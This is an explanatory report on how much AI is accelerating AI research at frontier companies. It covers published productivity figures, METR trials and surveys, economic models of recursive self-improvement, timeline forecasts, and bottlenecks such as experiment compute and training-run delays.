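Companies mostly publish figures on how much work their AI systems do, which are easy to mistake for figures on how much faster the company is moving. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, but that share would be the same whether the company was writing twice as much code as before or ten times as much. The share can also rise without much gain in productivity. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would still be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

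Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each of its engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. This figure at least measures a change in output, but it counts lines of code, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much total research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the same kind of formula as before gives an increase of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The answer barely changes if other work can partly replace coding or if each is nearly useless without the other. Kwa's central estimate is slightly lower, about 2.5 times.

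The calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2023. But AI tends to write longer programs for the same job, and people ask it for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. If AI's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long and half of it nearly worthless. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6. Anthropic could narrow this down by sampling old and new code and checking how much of each it could delete without losing anything.

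OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. *Research acceleration* reports 3.1 days of agent work for every human workday, but this figure counts only how long the agents run. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious fault. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding measures compute use, so it shows how much the company expects from its agents but not how much they accomplish.

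| Published figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 80% of new code | Who writes the code | How much code there is, and whether it is useful |
| Anthropic: 8 times as much code per engineer | Number of lines | Length and value of each line |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-days per human workday | Running time | Whether the work succeeds |

None of these figures can establish that AI has doubled the pace of research, but they make it hard to believe that AI has had no effect, especially since Anthropic's increase in code per person grew from 2.5 times in late 2025 to 8 times in the spring. Little of that rise can come from AI writing longer code than people would, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025.

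### Why staff reports run high

Researchers can easily misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took about 20% longer when they could use it.

The result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, because the developers used models from early 2025 and some developers hadn't had much practice with AI. But it is still good evidence of how reliable self-assessments are, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI was helping.

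Another problem is that AI can increase researchers' speed more than the value of their work. Suppose AI lets a researcher make ten charts in the time it used to take to make one. If only two of the charts are worth having, the researcher works ten times as fast but does only twice as much useful work. In METR's survey of AI users (2026), the median participant reported that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Looking back, participants estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold a year later. METR suspects that even these answers are too high.

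Anthropic's own surveys have been weaker. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That spring the company also appeared to say that Claude Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the claim was unclear. A strict reading is that Anthropic would gladly give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely.

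Greenblatt's formula gives another reason for doubt. Under it, four times the labour would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), even with no extra compute. But in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Either the staff were less than four times as productive or the formula is wrong. The twelvefold uplift in the October polls deserves at least as much caution.

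### Later trials and public discoveries

METR has since run an experiment that doesn't rely on people's own estimates of their speed. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it asked every participant to make the same model-training program run as fast as possible, and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

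This was a small pilot, and the task was the kind that AI does best, because the result can be graded by timing it. But the trial compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 rather than with no AI, so if Opus 4.6 already saved people time on the task, their total uplift from Fable 5 was more than 1.8. The trial also counted only the hours that people spent working, so it didn't measure time spent waiting for a long experiment to finish.

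Another approach is to look for the results of faster research in public records of discoveries. In an August 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records don't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity or on a company's choice of benchmarks. But they would show an acceleration inside AI companies only after a delay, because staff use new models before the public can. They also omit discoveries that companies keep secret, which would likely include better ways to train frontier models.

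## Would the speed-up feed on itself?

In an intelligence explosion, faster research would produce better AI, which would speed up the next round of research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. AI could instead double a company's pace of progress once, with no further acceleration. Rough estimates from past AI research suggest that an intelligence explosion would probably happen if AI did all the research, but the feedback was probably still too weak for one in mid-2026.

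### The standard model of research

Economists model technological progress with two opposing effects. More researchers speed it up, and past progress slows it down, because people tend to find the easy improvements first. The economist Charles Jones introduced a model of this kind in 1995, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software. Researchers usually measure it by efficiency, so doubling A means getting the same results from half the computing. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A:

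growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

This has the same form as Bostrom's equation, with effort divided by difficulty, but people can at least try to measure these quantities.

If λ and β are both 1 and the workforce never grows, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. To keep up its pace, a company would then have to double its workforce each time its software efficiency doubled. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier companies have done something like this, with staff growing two- to threefold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold.

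The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

### When AI does all the research

Once AI does all the research, better software also adds research labour, by making AI researchers more numerous or more capable. If an improvement halves the computing power each researcher needs, the same hardware can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling A also doubles the effective workforce when the gain goes into capability, though they call that assumption "potentially questionable".

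E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes, with c as a constant:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. Forethought works out what this would mean if software efficiency were doubling every month when full automation began, which it considers a plausible pace. For simplicity, these figures set λ to 1:

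| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

With an r of 0.7, progress fizzles out, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in the first ten months. At the historical rate of about threefold a year, the same gain would take a little over three years. An r below 1 therefore rules out growth that keeps accelerating, but not a sudden burst of progress that people would struggle to cope with.

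An r of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence. Forethought suggests that people might still hold progress near a steady rate by restricting AI research when progress seemed alarmingly fast and relaxing the restrictions when it slowed. Many governments managed COVID in much the same way.

An r above 1 can't last forever, because software will eventually approach physical limits. Nobody knows how much better it could get before then.

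### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. These values give an r of about 1.4.

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to 9.
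4. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so they assume that the first doubling takes that long.
5. Adding up nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, gives about 17 months.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since full automation | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
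| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

By the end, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The first five doublings take fourteen months and the last four take three months, so most of the warning time comes while progress still looks manageable.

If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because some problems must be solved in sequence and chips can only run so fast. The example is more believable for the first few doublings than for later ones.

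The calculation may also start too slowly, because it begins at today's pace even though full automation would itself add a huge number of researchers. If the first doubling took one month, as in Forethought's figures, all nine doublings would take less than four months.

The value of λ is more doubtful. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but one would expect it to be less than twice as fast because a larger workforce would duplicate some of its work. This matters because r determines only whether growth accelerates, while how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r but a λ of 1, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

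With a much smaller λ, feedback would accelerate progress much more slowly. Aschenbrenner's assumption that a million times more research effort makes progress ten times faster implies a λ of about 0.17. With the same r, a tenfold speed-up from feedback would then take more than ten years and about 70 doublings, which may well be more than are possible. The explosion Aschenbrenner describes would come mostly from the initial jump in the number of researchers. A company could therefore have an r above 1 and still see little acceleration from feedback.

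### Estimating r from past research

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of a field's software efficiency divided by the growth rate of its research workforce. If efficiency doubled three times while the workforce doubled twice, r was 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5.

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI did this calculation more carefully for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured progress by training efficiency and estimated research labour by counting the different people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three fields the data are compatible with an r below 1, which would mean that growth fizzles out.

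Counting authors is a crude way to measure research. Suppose software efficiency in a field rises eightfold while the number of authors rises fourfold, which gives an r of 1.5. If many of the improvements came from neighbouring fields, the true r could be lower or higher, and we couldn't tell which from the original count. It would be 1 if the combined workforce rose eightfold, and above 1.5 if the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the original one.

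The estimates may be too high because AI companies used far more chips every year during the period the data cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may also have needed the extra chips.

But most estimates leave out progress made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind, such as a better way to fine-tune a model or let it use tools, often improved performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The model of the speed-up may also undervalue more capable researchers, if no number of mediocre ones can replace a genius.

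Estimating r from training efficiency could bias the estimate in either direction. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run, not on how efficiently it can train them. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research improves both kinds of efficiency equally easily.

Forethought's report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had already concluded in March 2025 that r was probably above 1. It drew on earlier analyses by Epoch AI:

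| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by use of training data | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson considered computer vision the most relevant of these to frontier AI, and its range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. They also mentioned preliminary work suggesting that r was at least as high for language models.

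The two papers reach similar conclusions, but they are not independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's estimates and Eth and Davidson co-wrote both. Taken together, the evidence makes an r above 1 more likely than not, but gives little reason to reject a value of 0.8. Ho and Whitfill argue that the whole debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the data.

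### Why full automation may not be enough

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition, which also applies while people are still doing some of the research. They divide the feedback loop into three links and estimate how strongly each responds to the one before. For self-sustaining acceleration, the three have to multiply to more than 1:

(software's response to research effort) × (research effort's response to AI capability) × (AI capability's response to software) > 1

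Each response is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The first, the long-run response, is like r but counts computing as well as labour. When Chan and colleagues assume that doubling software quality doubles research labour, they in effect set the combined value of the other two responses to 1. Full automation doesn't guarantee that value, and even if it did, the first response might be below 1.

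Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop today, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. They set the first link to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. They estimate the third link from the historical relationship between training compute and index scores, which implies that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With these values, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which works out to an increase of roughly 15% per point.

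Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026, which would be an average gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, so total research effort, which includes computing for experiments, would have risen less.

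This is fairly good evidence that the loop was too weak over those 16 points as a whole, but poor evidence about the latest few. Even large improvements to early language models that couldn't write working code gave researchers almost no help, whereas a small improvement to a model that can nearly do a whole experiment might save them days. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising for reasons like this, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

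After this calculation was made, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reconsiders each part of the loop in light of that finding. He now thinks higher capability adds much more research labour than he had believed, because labour rose so quickly while capability rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He is also slightly more confident that extra labour raises total research effort without more computing power, and that extra effort improves AI. He concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way".

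Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If a company's kernels already run at half their maximum efficiency, AI can make them at most twice as fast. Progress might accelerate while AI makes gains like this, then slow when few remain.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

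The mathematician's version of this condition resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa ÷ σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

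Cunningham and colleagues estimate the equivalent number at about 0.6. An extra 1% improvement in software would then lead to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, adding up to 2.5% in all. The additional improvement is valuable, but it shrinks with each round. If the number were 1.1, each round would be larger than the last.

Progress can be very fast even when R is below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the number of human researchers speeds up progress without changing R, just as people in a busier city might catch a disease sooner without each of them infecting more people. Progress can also look ordinary for some time after R passes 1, because the extra improvements start small. A doubling in speed like the one at Anthropic therefore doesn't by itself show whether a company's R is above 1.

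The time it takes to turn an improvement into a better research system also limits the acceleration. If that takes six months and R is 1.5, an extra improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many researchers the company runs.

Burtsev illustrates the model with several scenarios. All of them start from the same rate of progress, chosen so that AI would reach broad human-level competence in 2050 without any feedback:

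| Feedback | Years to broad competence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| R never reaches 1 | 21 | 53 |
| R slightly above 1 for a while | 13 | 12 |
| R well above 1 for a while | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Strongest feedback | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and where to place the two milestones, so these are not forecasts. But they show that the feedback affects the second interval much more than the first. Someone who saw AI reach broad competence three years early might reasonably think that feedback had made little difference, even though it would later bring superintelligence forward by 22 years.

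Several companies could also pass the threshold together even if none has passed it alone. Suppose a 1% improvement at one company leads to a further 0.7% there and 0.4% at a rival that copies some of its methods, and that the same holds in reverse. Each company's own R is 0.7, but each 1% improvement leads to a further 1.1% across the two. Investigators looking inside a single company could miss this.

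### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, and argues that this speed-up could compound very quickly. If it does, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends on both the tenfold estimate and how strongly the speed-up feeds on itself.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also moved its forecasts much earlier. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before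 2028.

They used several methods to forecast when there will be a superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. Extending the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with only high-level supervision gives late 2027. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

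The earliest date, February 2027, came from the group's simulation of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up AI progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which was how they read METR's findings. Even the most aggressive version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. When something so unlikely under a model apparently happens, the model or the measurement may be wrong, but keeping only the matching histories treats both as correct. The other methods avoid this problem, but nearly all of them extrapolate from about a year of data from one company, much of it staff estimates.

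Mowshowitz (2026) also accepts METR's findings but is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

Forecasts from broader groups are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May on when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median answer among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, was 2047. Both answers assume that AI will reach this level before 2100, which the median respondent considered 80% likely.

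| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
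| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Better than highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

### Why the forecasts are decades apart

The broader panel answered before METR's assessment, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. The assessment was the biggest single reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts, and the project's most aggressive forecast moved by only a year or two. A similar change would leave the panel's medians in the 2040s.

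The milestones differ too, because an AI system could do all of an AI company's research and still be poor at most other jobs. The panel's definition also requires AI to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and the forecast date is when most panellists would agree that AI had met the definition. These details might add several years, but they can't explain why Lifland and colleagues give AI such a high chance of surpassing top experts at virtually everything before 2028, since that milestone requires AI to do at least as much.

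The larger disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to make rapid progress towards every other skill. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's assessment contains no evidence about this step. AI might need data from other kinds of work that a company can't produce on its own computers, and being better at AI research might not help it get that data quickly. Someone could therefore accept everything METR found and still expect superintelligence to take decades.

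Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up researchers as much as Anthropic's staff report. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli calculates is equivalent to working about 1.3 times as fast. This understates AI's total benefit, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it is far below the tenfold figure. A company extrapolating from the lower number would start with a much smaller speed-up.

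Few forecasters expected even the present speed-up. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters in August 2025 about AI speeding up AI research. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Anthropic appears to have achieved much of that speed-up within fourteen months.

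The larger panel also underestimated progress over a much shorter period. It predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that a preview of Claude Mythos had reached three hours and six minutes. This is a good reason to think the panel's dates for broader milestones are too late, though it doesn't show that they are twenty years too late.

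## What could slow it down?

When r is above 1, AI researchers find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find, but only if nothing else runs short. AI research also needs chips for experiments, data, months for training runs and, for now, people to do the tasks that AI can't. A shortage of any of these could keep the speed-up small or stop it from compounding.

### Compute for experiments

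A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same chips to run their experiments on. How much this would hold them back depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, researchers could make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. If they are complements, extra researchers would add little without more chips, because testing each good idea would take a lot of compute however clever its inventor was.

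Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% dearer relative to compute. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. If both matter equally at the start, the usual formula is:

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

With compute fixed, extra labour then has these effects:

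| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

An elasticity of 1 gives the formula that Cotra used to estimate labour uplift. At 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers at 2.58, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. Firms do this when the cheaper input is a good substitute for the more expensive one.

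The answer reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs kept growing, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay even though computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

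Better software wouldn't solve this problem. It reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same factor, so a company's chips can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as they accumulate. They think this is implausible, because if it were true, a human staff of constant size could have set off an explosion without any AI.

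The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

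A more important factor is how well small experiments predict results at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and might get better at this with more research. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. This is a large gain, but it happens only once. To escape the limit altogether, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

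The online essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a different reply. It argues that if a laboratory with the usual compute but far fewer researchers and much less time would make much less progress, a huge number of very fast AI researchers should make much more. But reducing labour can slow research far more than a proportional increase speeds it up. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting a laboratory's labour to a tenth reduces its research effort by 82%, while increasing its labour tenfold raises that effort by only 82%.

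### Tasks left to people

Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of the work in a laboratory instantaneous, but people still have to do the remaining tenth at their old speed. A project that took ten months now takes one. However much better AI gets at its nine-tenths, the project can never take less than a month, so the most the laboratory can speed up is tenfold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In general:

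overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share AI does ÷ AI's speed-up)

| Share left to people | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If people do half the work and AI already does the other half 100 times as fast, making the AI even faster would barely speed up the work overall, but automating more of the human half would help a lot. A tenfold limit on the overall speedup isn't very reassuring, because it would still allow ten years of progress in one year.

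The limit of ten assumes that every project needs the leftover tasks in a fixed proportion, but real laboratories have some freedom to vary the mix. If people are slow to choose the best experiment, AI can run the five most promising ones instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model that allows for this. With the value it assumes for how easily some tasks can replace others, research effort would be limited to about 370 times its human level if people still did a tenth of the tasks. Reaching that limit would require practically unlimited AI labour, and the assumed value is uncertain, but the result shows how much the limit depends on whether a laboratory can work around its slowest tasks.

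The share left to people may also keep shrinking. In the simple version, the limit rises from 10 to 20 when the leftover share falls from 10% to 5%, and to 40 when it falls to 2.5%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The paper's model includes several research fields that make one another more productive and an economy that funds more research as it grows. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere are enough for growth in the model to become infinite within six years.

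That result depends heavily on the "fast enough" condition. If AI quickly took over 99% of the work and then made no progress on the last 1%, the limit would stay at 100. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest.

Tadepalli tries to estimate whether automation has been fast enough to produce an intelligence explosion with fixed chips and a fixed human staff. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research each chip yields on the tasks AI already does. An explosion needs both to improve. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to people would limit progress, and with capability gains alone, the company would only spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

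Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1:

| | What has to double | Doublings for each doubling of research so far | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The limit set by tasks left to people | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | The supply of AI labour | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, an explosion happened in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. Explosions happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so a good measurement inside one frontier company could greatly raise or lower the 49% figure.

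This is surprising if one expects people to be the bottleneck. But the capability figure comes from METR's time horizons, which are based mostly on coding and other tasks with clear instructions. If people are left mostly with the messy tasks, capability progress is slower than estimated. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training. Research can't do without compute, so including it could lower the 49% but not raise it.

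### The delay between generations

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and a model can't help design its successor until it has been trained itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time one pass through this feedback loop takes the generation time. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. AI progress also comes in steps, which can last for months.

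A generation time of three months allows four steps a year. If each model is twice as capable as the last, capability rises 16-fold in a year. If the gains grow from twofold to fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, it rises 1,024-fold. This is faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any number of years. It can become infinite in a finite time only if the steps shorten quickly enough. Halving each step, from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, is enough, because infinitely many steps then fit into two years. Steps of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, where the nth step takes 1/n of a year, don't shrink fast enough.

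The same delay also affects more modest forecasts, which are worrying even without infinite growth. In the worked example of a tenfold speed-up in 17 months, software efficiency doubles nine times. Each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the last takes about two weeks. The AI researchers would have to either make several doublings' worth of improvements between large training runs or manage without large training runs.

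The time it takes to train new models might slow an intelligence explosion, but there may be ways to shorten it. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model through further training and better tools instead of starting from scratch. Better software can also shorten the training run itself. If training becomes 16 times as efficient, a company can train a model as good as its last one in about six days instead of three months. It could instead train a better model, using four times the effective compute, in about three weeks. Every gain in efficiency has to be split between making the model better and finishing it sooner. Nobody knows how far either method can go.

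Some improvement loops are much shorter than a training run. An AI agent can rewrite the program that provides its tools and instructions, and test the new version within seconds. At the other extreme, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. That seems right, since an agent with perfect tools still runs on the same model.

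Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Growth first accelerates as AI shortens the generation time from a human pace to a machine pace. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth continues at a steady but very fast exponential rate. Later it levels off, perhaps because the hardware or the current kind of neural network has reached its limits.

Early measurements of the feedback loop are hard to interpret. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the economists' standard equation, capability would go on to reach infinity, but the same figures also fit growth that keeps accelerating without ever reaching it. Which happens depends on the whole future course of the feedback loop, so no measurement over a short period can settle the question. Ord would still count strong feedback today as limited evidence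 for an explosion, and recommends tracking generation times too.

### How many researchers can work at once

Time also limits what a large workforce can do. In the standard model of research, which includes a penalty for duplicated work, a company could still make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them, and probably repeat the process several times.

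Better tools can raise the limit. With an accurate simulator of the production line, the engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents, as an example. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

So r is no longer enough to predict an explosion. If it is below 1, AI research on fixed inputs still fizzles out. If it is above 1, there are three possibilities:

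- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

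AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share what they know. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a lot, but only once. After that, raising it further is another research problem. He adds that today's copies think too much alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Better AI researchers could speed up progress even where adding more of them would not. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights come one after another, so faster thinking produces them sooner but adding AI agents doesn't. An AI that thinks faster would still have to wait for its experiments. Within a week, it might develop an algorithm that needs only thought and a quick test, but a new way of training frontier models would take as long as the runs needed to test it.

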